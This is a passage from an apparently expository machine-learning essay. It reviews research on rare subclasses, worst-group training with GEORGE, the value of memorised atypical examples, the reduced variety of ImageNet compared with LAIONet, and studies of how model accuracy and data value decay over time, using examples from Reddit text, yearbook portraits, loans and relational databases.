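They prove that the harm from rarity can be almost total. In their example, each of two classes has a common subclass and a rare one, and the rare one has share a. A hidden attribute goes with one class in the common subclasses and with the other class in the rare ones, much as if drains were common in patients with collapsed lungs and rare in everyone else. For some distributions of this kind, when a linear model is trained on the pooled data, its accuracy on the worst subclass shrinks to zero in proportion to a. When it is trained for the worst subclass,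 that accuracy approaches 100%. Because the distributions are specially constructed, the proof doesn't establish how badly pooled training usually does.

If nobody has labelled the subclasses, the failure itself offers a way to find them. A model must perform equally well on two subclasses if their features have the same distribution, because its predictions depend only on the features. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the features separate the subclasses to some extent. Sohoni and colleagues use this in their method, GEORGE:

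1. Train a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, take the features from the network's second-to-last layer, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster them. The program chooses the number of clusters and makes an extra search for small ones.
3. Train a new network to minimise the average loss in whichever cluster currently has the highest.

If cluster g has n_g examples, the third step minimises

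max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), with the sum running over the examples in g

In the 95-to-5 example, reducing the rare subclass's error from 40% to 30% lowers the pooled error by 0.5 percentage points but the worst-subclass error by 10 points.

The table compares GEORGE with pooled training on four datasets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. The digit task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 after 95% of the 8s have been removed. The CelebA task is to classify people as blond or not, and the ISIC task is to classify skin lesions as malignant or not. The figures are percentages except for ISIC, where they are AUCs.

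| Dataset | Worst subclass, pooled | Worst subclass, GEORGE | Overall, pooled | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

The improvement of "up to 22 percentage points" reported in the abstract comes from a variant of the Waterbirds test in which the validation set, used to decide when to stop training, gives more weight to the rare subclasses. This is realistic if someone has a more balanced validation set, but it supplies some information about the target.

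On CelebA, where only 6% of blond people are men, GEORGE's accuracy on blond men fell far short of the 89.3% that the same kind of training reached with true subclass labels. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. With features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, one cluster was 93% blond men, and accuracy on blond men rose to 87.3%. These features did worse than GEORGE's own on the other datasets.

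Neither GEORGE nor training with true subclass labels improved results on ISIC, probably because the lesions that needed a biopsy were inherently harder to classify. Clinicians found them harder too. The clustering still revealed that nearly half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them very easy to classify and raised the overall AUC. On Waterbirds, the pooled model's accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% in the worst cluster and 63.3% in the worst true subclass. The clusters therefore understated the problem, but much less than the overall accuracy did.

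### Why rare examples need memorising

Training for the worst cluster gives rare examples more influence. Data cleaning often reduces their influence by removing the examples that look least like the rest of their class. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to be careful about removing such examples.

A model *memorises* an example's label if it gets the example right only because the example was in the training set. Feldman measures this as the probability of a correct prediction with the example in the training set, minus the probability without it. If 95% of networks trained on an image of an unusual stool classify it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without the image do so, the memorisation value is 0.75.

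He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare, and assumes that a learner can't do well on a subpopulation until it has seen a member. Some subpopulations then appear exactly once in the training set. Let f be the unknown frequency of a subpopulation. Given that just one of the n training examples came from it, its expected frequency is

τ = E[f²(1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f(1 − f)^(n−1)]

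Each such example that the model fails to fit adds at least τ to the expected error. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common proportional to 1/i. Here τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Multiplying τ by the number of these examples gives 8%. With ten classes, a model that ignores them still guesses some correctly, which lowers the added error to about 7 percentage points. This is substantial compared with the best achievable error of about 15%.

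Some of the isolated examples come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, and fitting them is practically useless. But a single example isn't enough to determine how common its subpopulation is, so a learner can't fit the useful examples without also fitting the useless ones.

The calculation assumes that the training set and the target have the same mix of subpopulations. It supports keeping rare examples when the target is as varied as the training set, but it does not apply to subpopulations that never occur in the target.

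### What happens when the memorised examples are removed

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on standard image datasets. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

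About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than average, even though many of them were mislabelled or showed nothing recognisable.

The theory also predicts that a memorised image helps with a few similar test images. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of them paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, and on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall drop came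 from those 888 images.

The CIFAR-100 result probably overstates the benefit for new images. Feldman and Zhang chose which training images to remove by their effect on the same test images they used to measure the loss. Where the effect exceeded 40 points, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, which are less likely to occur in use. However, more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. The ImageNet removal didn't use the test images for selection, so its smaller effect is more trustworthy.

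### Combining features seen only once

A rare example might also help with inputs that look quite different from it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies models that combine several features, some of which appeared only once in training.

In their linear model, the label is the sum of the contributions of the features present, plus noise. Suppose an example has four common features and one that appears nowhere else. Other examples determine the contributions of the common features, and subtracting these from the label leaves the contribution of the rare one, plus noise. The model can then predict the label of a new example that combines several rare features, even if no training example contained any two of them together. If the new example has t rare features and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is of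 order σ²t, up to a logarithmic factor.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in neural networks by training them to add three digits, each shown in a separate image. The training data also included ten handwritten characters from another collection, each of which had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once. The test inputs combined two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. A strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented memorisation, raised the loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer onwards had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorisation helped only when the network's design suited the task.

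The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it measured whether networks could recombine memorised images. A new photograph of a rare kind of chair would be a harder test. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorisation can hurt composition if a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with something irrelevant.

### When to drop an atypical example

Whether cleaning helps depends on what else in the training set resembles the example. Suppose a filter flags 100 atypical images in a ten-class dataset, and 30 of them are mislabeled.

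If all 100 images belong to common subclasses, a model can learn the right labels from the other members. Dropping the 100 images loses almost no useful information and removes 30 errors. Feldman notes that memorising a mislabelled example of this kind is unnecessary and can do harm.

If each image is instead the only one of its subclass, a model that fits all 100 labels, 30 of which are wrong, will classify 70 of the subclasses correctly. A model trained without the images has to guess and will get roughly ten right, so keeping them is clearly better. Feldman's theorem for noisy labels has a similar condition. Fitting an isolated example helps if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, and it helps more when the margin is larger.

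*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, stresses that a mislabelled example and a useful member of a rare subpopulation can be statistically indistinguishable during training. A filter that drops hard-to-learn examples will remove both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising many wrong labels may degrade performance, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

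A person can often tell by looking whether an unusual example is mislabelled, like a table labelled "chair", or a rare member of its class, like an odd-looking stool. For a large dataset, it seems sensible to have people check the isolated examples first, since automatic filters are least reliable on these and each may be the only one of its kind. However, people can't tell from the images alone whether the subclass occurs in the target data.

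### ImageNet and the variety that annotators removed

ImageNet is an example of how selection can affect the variety within a class. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each class and paid people to select the ones that showed it. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a comparable collection, LAIONet, without anyone looking at the pictures. They searched LAION, a set of 400 million images with captions, for captions that matched the ImageNet classes. LAIONet has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

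"What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION" measures variety with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A class is less varied when the lists for pairs of its images are more similar on average. The abstract calls this similarity "dramatically higher" in ImageNet than in LAIONet. LAIONet was significantly more varied in almost two thirds of the classes.

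Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and they tended to do worse in classes where LAIONet was more varied. If the target is pictures as they appear on the web, ImageNet has too many typical examples, and its OOD images are the ones that look most like textbook illustrations.

Shirali and Hardt have good evidence that the annotators contributed to ImageNet's images being less varied than LAIONet's. ImageNetV2, a later replication of ImageNet's test set, comes in versions that differ in how many annotators had to agree on an image. The images were about as varied as LAIONet's in the version with an average agreement of 73%, and more like ImageNet's in the version with 93%.

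Wrong labels could account for some of the drop in accuracy, since nobody checked the LAIONet images by eye. But CLIP classified both collections about equally well, with a difference of only 2%. CLIP had an advantage, however, because LAION's creators had used it to discard images that didn't match their captions. When Shirali and Hardt matched the captions with a different text model, the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained models fell by 10 to 15 points, so the result doesn't depend on using CLIP for that step.

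### Subclasses and pretrained models

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch or nearly so. People now usually start from a model pretrained on a large dataset, which weakens one of Feldman's assumptions. A model pretrained on many images of stools may recognise them even if the later training set contains none. Repeating Feldman and Zhang's experiments on a large pretrained model would require pretraining it thousands of times, so the value of memorised examples in such models remains uncertain.

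The link between a subclass's share of the training data and a model's accuracy on it looks weaker than the older work suggests. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on part of a dataset and fine-tuned them on 11 versions of the rest, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the number of examples constant. In the most sensitive case, accuracy on a subgroup rose by about 14 points over the full range. In others it didn't change. For example, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any.

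Neither a subgroup's rarity nor the original model's poor performance on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help. X-rays with support devices, such as tubes, were under 20% of the original training data, yet adding more didn't reduce the loss on them. Alloula and colleagues propose that subgroup proportions matter only if the model's internal features separate the subgroups. They prove a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only the last layer. If two subgroups have nearly the same features within each class, changing their proportions has nearly the same effect on both subgroups' accuracy.

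This fits Sohoni and colleagues' point that a large gap in accuracy requires separable features. It also suggests an easy test to run before collecting more data, which is whether the features separate the subclass from the rest. But the original models were trained on both subgroups, so the experiments don't cover a subclass that is new to the model.

Accuracy gaps between subclasses certainly haven't disappeared. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports classifiers on top of fixed features from MobileNet, a small image network, that averaged 76.3% but reached only 57.3% on the worst group. For medical images, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for subclasses in 223,228 chest X-rays. Their model had to detect an enlarged heart, and they clustered the test images using its predictions together with features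 from a general-purpose model of images and text:

| Measure | Range over groups defined by patient and image records | Range over 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

The discovered groups differ much more, but the method exaggerates the differences. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could group images with high scores together, and such a group will almost automatically have a high detection rate and many false alarms. In the group with a detection rate of 0.98, the model cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. The share of patients with enlarged hearts also ranged from 8% to 61% across the groups, which affects accuracy. Only one group differed significantly in AUC, which is a fairer comparison.

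*AIA²* (2026), which clusters text in the same way, argues that clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by predictions alone mixes unrelated inputs. Many of the X-ray groups corresponded to something recognisable, most often the angle of the image or a device such as a pacemaker, but others remained unexplained. In two groups with support devices and otherwise unknown characteristics, the detection rates were 39% and 15%, a difference that an expert would want to investigate.

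Newer methods can describe a subclass in words. *DEXTER* (2025) finds words that strongly activate a class in the network, then uses CLIP to pick out the matching images. It beat earlier methods on the worst group in CelebA and roughly equalled them on Waterbirds. *BehaviorBox* (2025) extends the search to differences between language models, and notes that earlier methods mostly dealt with image classification. GEORGE is still used as a baseline, for example in *CB-SLICE* (2026). One score in that comparison checks only the ten images that best fit each discovered group, so a method can score well even if the rest of the group is a poor match. GEORGE's results on CelebA suggest that those other images matter when the groups are used for training.

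A further complication of worst-group training is that the worst group can change. *UNMASK* (2026) divides online comments into 16 groups by the identity mentioned and whether the comment is toxic. Ordinary training and four methods of removing misleading cues had average accuracies across the groups within 0.6 points of each other, but the four methods reduced the spread between groups from 14.2 points to between 7.6 and 9.3. Compared with the average of the other three methods, UNMASK's own method was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. Its lower score on the worst group therefore reflects that it misses more toxic comments but flags fewer harmless ones, and someone who mainly wanted to avoid flagging harmless comments might still prefer it.

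## Studies of real datasets by date

Subclass labels are often missing, but many datasets record when their examples were collected. Researchers can therefore train a model on one period and test it on another. Studies that do this often merge two questions:

- How much accuracy does a finished model lose as the test data move away from its last training date?
- Do the oldest examples in the training set help or harm the model on later data?

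A model's loss of accuracy after training does not show whether the older examples in its training set helped or hurt. Suppose a model trained on ten years of loans loses 6 points of accuracy in the two years after training. A model trained on only the last three of those ten years might lose 8 points because it had too few examples, or 4 because it avoided misleading older loans.

Let E(S, τ) be the error in period τ of a model trained on the set S. For training data that end at time t and a test h years later,

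ageing = E(all data up to t, t + h) − E(all data up to t, t)

effect of old data = E(all data up to t, t + h) − E(recent data up to t, t + h)

Researchers can measure how a model ages by testing it on two periods. Measuring the effect of old data requires testing two models on the same period, both trained on the same newest data but only one also trained on older data. A fair comparison would also give both models the same number of training updates and tune both on recent data. Few studies of datasets with dates make this comparison, and many measure only ageing.

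### The value of seven-year-old text

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how quickly text loses its value for predicting the next word in a sentence. They used posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit:

1. They divided the text from 2006 to 2018 into periods of about 100 million words or more. The early periods last up to four years, and those from 2012 onwards last a month.
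2. Within each period, they trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with 45 million parameters, on sets of 1.25 to 40 million words.
3. They tested the models on held-out text from every other period.
4. For each test period, they fitted a curve to show how the loss falls as a model gets more text from that same period. From the curve they read off how much same-period text would give the same loss as the older text.

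The *equivalent size* of older text is the amount of current text that would train a model equally well. If a model trained on 50 million old words does as well as one trained on 40 million current words, the old text has kept 80% of its value. By this measure, 100 MB of text was worth about 50 MB of current text after seven to eight years.

Using current text as the standard helps separate a model's ageing from the growing difficulty of the text. Reddit's topics became more diverse over the years, and the loss rose for all the models, whatever their age, so comparing raw losses would have counted some of this added difficulty as ageing.

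The 50% figure corresponds to a fairly small change in the model's predictions. Valavi and colleagues note that, near the full 100 MB, a change of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a difference of roughly 50 MB in equivalent size. A rise of 0.1 lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next word by about 10% on (geometric) average. This sensitivity also makes the estimates noisy, and in August 2017 some models had equivalent sizes above 100 MB. The curves have small yearly ripples, which suggest that text from the same season is slightly more useful than text from half a year earlier or later.

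The figure also depends on the amount of text. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data, because a model trained on it converges to the old distribution. The threshold model of De Silva and colleagues shows how this works. There, n old examples at a distance of d standard deviations give an expected squared error of d² + 1/n, and n current examples give 1/n. The old examples are therefore worth n/(1 + nd²) current ones. For d = 0.16:

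| Old examples | Worth in current examples | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 4% |
| unlimited | 39 | 0% |

The shift is the same in every row, but the share of its value that the older data keeps falls from 80% to almost nothing. Valavi and colleagues report the same tendency in the Reddit data, where the choice of period mattered more as the training sets grew. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to current language models, which train on far more text.

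### When adding the old text would do harm

All of those measurements come from models trained on text from a single period, so the experiment measured ageing and not the effect of adding older text to current training data.

The claim that old data can lower accuracy is theoretical. Valavi and colleagues show that a dataset collected over a long time is equivalent to one of the same size from a single moment in the past. Deleting everything older than that moment leaves less data, but what remains is more current. This improves the model if the value per example rises by a larger factor than the amount of data falls. For example, if 100 MB collected over ten years has kept 50% of its value, it is equivalent to 50 MB of current data. If the newest 60 MB has kept 90%, it is equivalent to 54 MB, so deleting the other 40 MB improves the model. Valavi and colleagues describe an algorithm that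 repeats this step until it no longer helps, but they do not report running it on the Reddit text.

Text that has lost half of its value can still be useful. In the threshold model, old examples keep half of their value when nd² = 1, which is also the largest value of nd² at which adding old data can never make the result worse. With 100 current examples and d² = 0.01, adding 100 old ones helps: the squared error is 0.0075, the same as 133 current examples would give. With 1,000 current examples and the same shift, adding 1,000 old ones makes the result much worse, because the squared error is then 0.003, the same as only 333 current examples would give.

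These numbers do not transfer directly to a language model, which is not a threshold and whose loss falls more slowly as data are added. Still, the halving of value at 100 MB suggests, if anything, that adding seven-year-old text to 100 MB of current text would help rather than hurt. The argument for deletion applies mainly to organisations that collect a lot of current data. Valavi and colleagues advise small firms to focus on building up a stock of data and larger firms to focus on collecting new data quickly.

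They also acknowledge that giving old data a small weight would work better than deleting it. But the right weight depends on the size of the dataset, so a firm that tunes the weights on a small sample to save money will give recent data too little weight. They cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), which comes closer to testing old data directly and found little evidence that historical search data improved a search engine's results.

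### Cross-period matrices for portraits, reviews and papers

A *cross-period matrix* has one row for each training cutoff and one column for each test period. Holzinger and Colletti filled in such matrices for three datasets:

- 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, classified as male or female
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, with the star rating as the label
- scientific papers posted on arXiv from 2000 to 2025, sorted into seven subject categories by title and abstract.

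The model in row i was trained on data through period i. The diagonal entry is its accuracy on held-out examples from period i, and the entries to the right are its accuracy on later periods. Holzinger and Colletti average the diagonal, average all the entries to the right of it, and call the difference *decay*.

Types of model differed most on the portraits. Convolutional and residual networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were the most accurate on portraits from their training period and lost the most points on later ones. A multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged, lost the fewest. Frozen encoders, which are pretrained on other images and then given a new last layer while the rest stays unchanged, fell between the two.

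Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models decay fastest when they fit their own period most closely, because the details that best separate the classes in one period are the first to change. But a model that starts at 69% in a two-class task has only 19 points to lose before it is guessing, while a model that starts at 93% has 43. The last column of this table, calculated from their averages, takes this into account:

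| Model | Own period | Later periods | Points lost | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

By this measure, the convolutional network is among the most stable models in the table, and is also the most accurate on later portraits. Someone choosing a model to use for decades without retraining would still prefer it.

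Early cutoffs also count heavily in the averages. The 1905 cutoff has 103 later test years and the 2012 cutoff has one, so the earliest quarter of the cutoffs supplies about 44% of the later entries. The ranking in the averages is reversed at the 1944 cutoff, where frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and convolutional networks lost 16.7. With training data up to 1978, every family of models was more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978.

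The results for reviews partly support the conclusion. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, were among the most accurate in their own period. When training stopped in the first half of 2014, they had higher error on later reviews than a simple network that ignores word order. But when it stopped in 2017, one of them had the second-lowest error of all 19 models. For arXiv papers, most models had an AUC between 97% and 98% in their own period and dropped about 3 points on later papers, whatever their design.

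The text results probably understate ageing. All the models relied on pretrained encoders, mostly RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. A classifier "trained up to 2005" therefore used word representations learned partly from later text. Holzinger and Colletti recognise that RoBERTa's pretraining had already covered the vocabulary of later papers. They also report that in Wild-Time (2022), an earlier benchmark for time-stamped data, performance fell by roughly 20% on a related arXiv task, and methods designed for changing data did little to reduce the drop.

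### Why the matrix cannot show the effect of old data

Each row of the matrix uses all the training data in the row below it plus one more period, so comparing neighbouring rows shows what the newest data add. Measuring what the oldest data add would require models whose training data begin later, such as one trained on portraits from 1950 to 1970 to compare with one trained on portraits from 1905 to 1970. Holzinger and Colletti trained no such models.

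Suppose the model trained on portraits up to 1970 is 80% accurate on those from 1980. Dropping the pre-1950 portraits might raise this to 84% if they are harmful or lower it to 76% if they are useful, but the existing matrix would be the same in either case.

An improvement from one row to the next isn't clear evidence of drift either. The later model was trained on more recent examples, but also on more examples in total, so its accuracy might have improved even without drift.

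### Harder test years

Iovine and colleagues try to separate ageing from any extra difficulty in the later data by dividing the accuracy of the old model by that of a model trained in the test year:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A(t, τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model trained in year t. The summary for several test years is the old model's average accuracy over those years divided by the average accuracy of the models trained in those years.

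In their example, a yearbook model from around 1970 was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own time and 77% accurate on later ones. The summary ratio was close to 90%, which implies that models trained in the later years reached only about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from the later portraits being harder and 9 from the model's age. Differences in difficulty between years also help explain how models trained up to 1978 could do better on later portraits than on those from 1978.

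The method can rank models differently than raw accuracy does. On satellite images of land use, a model based on contrastive pretraining and one fine-tuned year by year had nearly the same accuracy in their own periods, 32.8% and 32.5%. On later images, their accuracy fell to 21.3% and 27.1%, and their ratios were 63% and 76%.

Iovine and colleagues also estimate that a drop in accuracy takes about six years to become clear for every method, which they take as a sign of a common limit. But the test covered only six years, and they recorded a value of 7 whenever no clear drop occurred. For the fine-tuned model, eight of the ten values were 7, so its average mostly reflects the length of the test.

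The ratio also hides the cases in which older data were most useful. A model trained only on the test year may have too few examples, and a model trained on older data can then outperform it. Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1 in such cases, which keeps the scale simple.

### Retraining on recent loans

Companies that retrain models regularly have to decide how far back the training data should go. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared several retraining policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The model predicted whether a borrower would default from ten facts about the loan, and the researchers tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018.

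| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Train once, on loans from before 2010 | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| The same model, with its probabilities adjusted every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Retrain or adjust only after signs of drift | 0.641 | 0.032 |

(Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted probability of default and the actual frequency.)

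Yearly retraining clearly improved the ranking of borrowers, but this does not show that loans from before 2010 are harmful. The model without retraining was trained on two and a half years of loans and no newer ones, so it may have done worse because it lacked recent data. Rahman and Tabassum did not test retraining each year on *all* past loans, which would have shown whether limiting the window to three years helps.

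The policy in the last row retrained the model only once in nine years and adjusted its probabilities twice, yet achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining. However, Rahman and Tabassum set the policy's thresholds with hindsight, using the same nine years on which they tested it.

### All past data and the newest data in databases

A more direct comparison comes from Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*. They studied twelve prediction tasks on four databases whose tables refer to one another, such as the users, posts and votes of a question-and-answer site. As each new batch of data arrived, they trained models in four ways:

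- from scratch on all data so far
- starting from the previous model, on all data so far
- starting from the previous model, on the newest batch only
- starting from the previous model, with half of the examples from the newest batch and half from older data.

The table gives the average errors for five tasks that involve predicting a number. Lower is better, and errors can be compared only within a row.

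| Task | From scratch, all data | Previous model, all data | Previous model, newest batch | Previous model, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate of an advertisement | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Finishing position of a racing driver | 3.106 | 3.256 | 3.408 | 3.278 |
| Votes for a post | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Success rate of a clinical-trial site | 0.393 | 0.428 | 0.395 | 0.419 |
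| Adverse events in a clinical trial | 48.1 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 |

Comparing the second and third columns of results comes closest to a test with and without old data. Leaving out the old data lowered the error by 8% for trial sites and by 1% for adverse events. It raised the error by 5% for racing drivers and made little difference in the other two tasks. These results don't support a general rule in favour of either all past data or the newest batch.

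Even this comparison lacks a model trained without old data, because the models trained on the newest batch started from parameters already trained on earlier batches. Training a model from scratch on the newest batch alone would show the effect of removing old data entirely.

Training from scratch was also at a disadvantage on large tasks. Each training session was limited to 2,000 updates of 128 examples, or 256,000 examples in total. The task on votes on posts had 2.45 million training examples, so a model trained from scratch could use only about a tenth of them. The other models continued from earlier sessions and could receive many more updates. Peleška and Šír conclude that fine-tuning consistently outperforms training from scratch, but some of its advantage may come from the extra training. Training from scratch still had the lowest error in two of the five tasks.

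The best training method may depend on how far ahead the model has to predict. For racing drivers, training on the newest batch gave the highest error when all future periods counted equally. When each period counted a tenth as much as the one before it, the same method gave the lowest error, 3.293, against 3.358 for training from scratch and 3.466 for the previous model with all data. Older data may have helped with the more distant races, but this is one task with fewer than 1,300 test examples.

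Peleška and Šír conclude that the changes over time confirm concept drift, partly because average labels changed in most tasks and partly because models with later cutoffs usually predicted better. But the average label can change when only the mix of inputs changes, and later cutoffs also provide more data. Their results are therefore consistent with concept drift in the narrow sense but do not establish it.

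### Dividing a rise in error into inputs and label rules

If labelled test data exist for both periods, we can ask how much of a rise in error comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed P(y|x). For a fixed model, let r_old(x) be the probability that its answer for input x is wrong under the old P(y|x), and r_new(x) the same probability under the new one. Then

new error − old error = Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] r_old(x) + Σ P_new(x) [r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

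where both sums run over all inputs. The first sum is the *input part*, which is the change in error if the inputs had changed and the label rule had not. The second is the *label-rule part*.

The calculation requires the error that the model would make on the new inputs under the old label rule. We can't observe this error, but we can estimate it by weighting each old test example by P_new(x)/P_old(x). We get the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 75% chance of being new, the weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

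The furniture classifier misclassifies 2% of office chairs and 30% of stools, so its overall error rate is 4.8% when there are nine office chairs for every stool and 16% when there are equal numbers of each. Suppose the mix changed in this way between 2015 and 2025. Weighting the 2015 test photographs to match the 2025 mix gives an error rate of 16%. If the measured error rate in 2025 is also 16%, the input part of the increase is 11.2 points and the label-rule part is zero. The labels on the old photographs are still correct, so the remedy is to give stools more weight.

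The house-buyer's news articles are the opposite case. If the mix of articles stays the same but the reader's interests reverse, reweighting the old articles changes nothing. The whole rise in error is in the label-rule part, and the remedy is to relabel or drop the old articles.

### Topics and next words on Reddit

Next-word prediction, where the input is the preceding text and the label is the next word, can involve both kinds of change. The inputs change if people write more about politics and less about music, and the label rule changes if the same words come to have a different continuation. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that "XP" would be a likely word after "download windows" in 2002 and "10" in 2020.

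They repeated their Reddit measurements within single topics, using 100 MB of text for each, and estimated how long the text took to lose half of its value:

| Topic | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

Even with the topic held fixed, hockey text lost half of its value in under three years, so a changing mix of topics can't be the whole explanation. Inputs also change within the topic, as new players and teams bring new names into the preceding text, so the loss within hockey isn't purely due to a change in the label rule.

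The half-lives come from fitting a smooth exponential decline, which suits some topics better than others. The 169-year half-life for history is extrapolated from a dataset that covers little more than a decade, and means only that the decline was too slow to measure well. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value around 2015 and was least useful in February 2016, during the US presidential campaign. A window based on the average half-life would have been too short before that drop and too long after it.

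### Where the division fails

The size of each part can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the furniture mix changes as before, and the error on stools also rises from 30% to 40% because some stools now count as tables. The total error is then 21%, a rise of 16.2 points. If we change the inputs first, the input part is 11.2 points and the label-rule part is 5 points. If we change the label rule first, while stools are still rare, the label-rule part is 1 point and the input part is 15.2 points. Both calculations are correct, so the order should be stated with the result.

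A more serious problem is that the two periods may share few inputs. If a classifier can date every laptop photograph correctly, no old example resembles a new one, and the weights are either close to zero or enormous. The old data then contain no evidence about how people in 1992 would have labelled a laptop from 2022. Even with some overlap, a few examples can dominate the estimate. If a kind of input grows from 2% to 50% of the data, 1,000 old test examples include only about 20 of that kind, and those 20 determine half of the estimate.

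In this division, a changed mix of subclasses can also look like a changed label rule if the inputs do not reveal the subclass. Suppose two types of borrower look identical in a lender's data, but 10% of one type default and 30% of the other. With equal numbers of each, 20% of these borrowers default. If the riskier type grows to three quarters of them, the rate rises to 25%. P(y|x) has changed, although each type still defaults at the same rate. If the lender recorded the fact that distinguishes the types, the same change would appear as a change in the inputs. Whether a shift counts as within-class variability or concept drift can therefore depend on which columns the dataset includes.

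Rahman and Tabassum's loan results illustrate a simpler check that doesn't rely on matching inputs. Their yearly adjustment could raise or lower the predicted probabilities but not change how the model ranked borrowers. It removed most of the excess calibration error relative to yearly retraining but did not improve the AUC. So a change in the overall default rate was at most part of the problem, and the recent loans also contained information about *which* borrowers were riskier. That information could concern new kinds of borrower, a changed relation between the ten facts and default, or patterns that the early data set was too small to show.

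A large label-rule part doesn't always mean that the old labels are misleading. In Webb and colleagues' factory example, a model that always predicts "not defective" has an error 5 points lower on the improved product. The division assigns the whole drop to the label rule, although "not defective" is still the best prediction.
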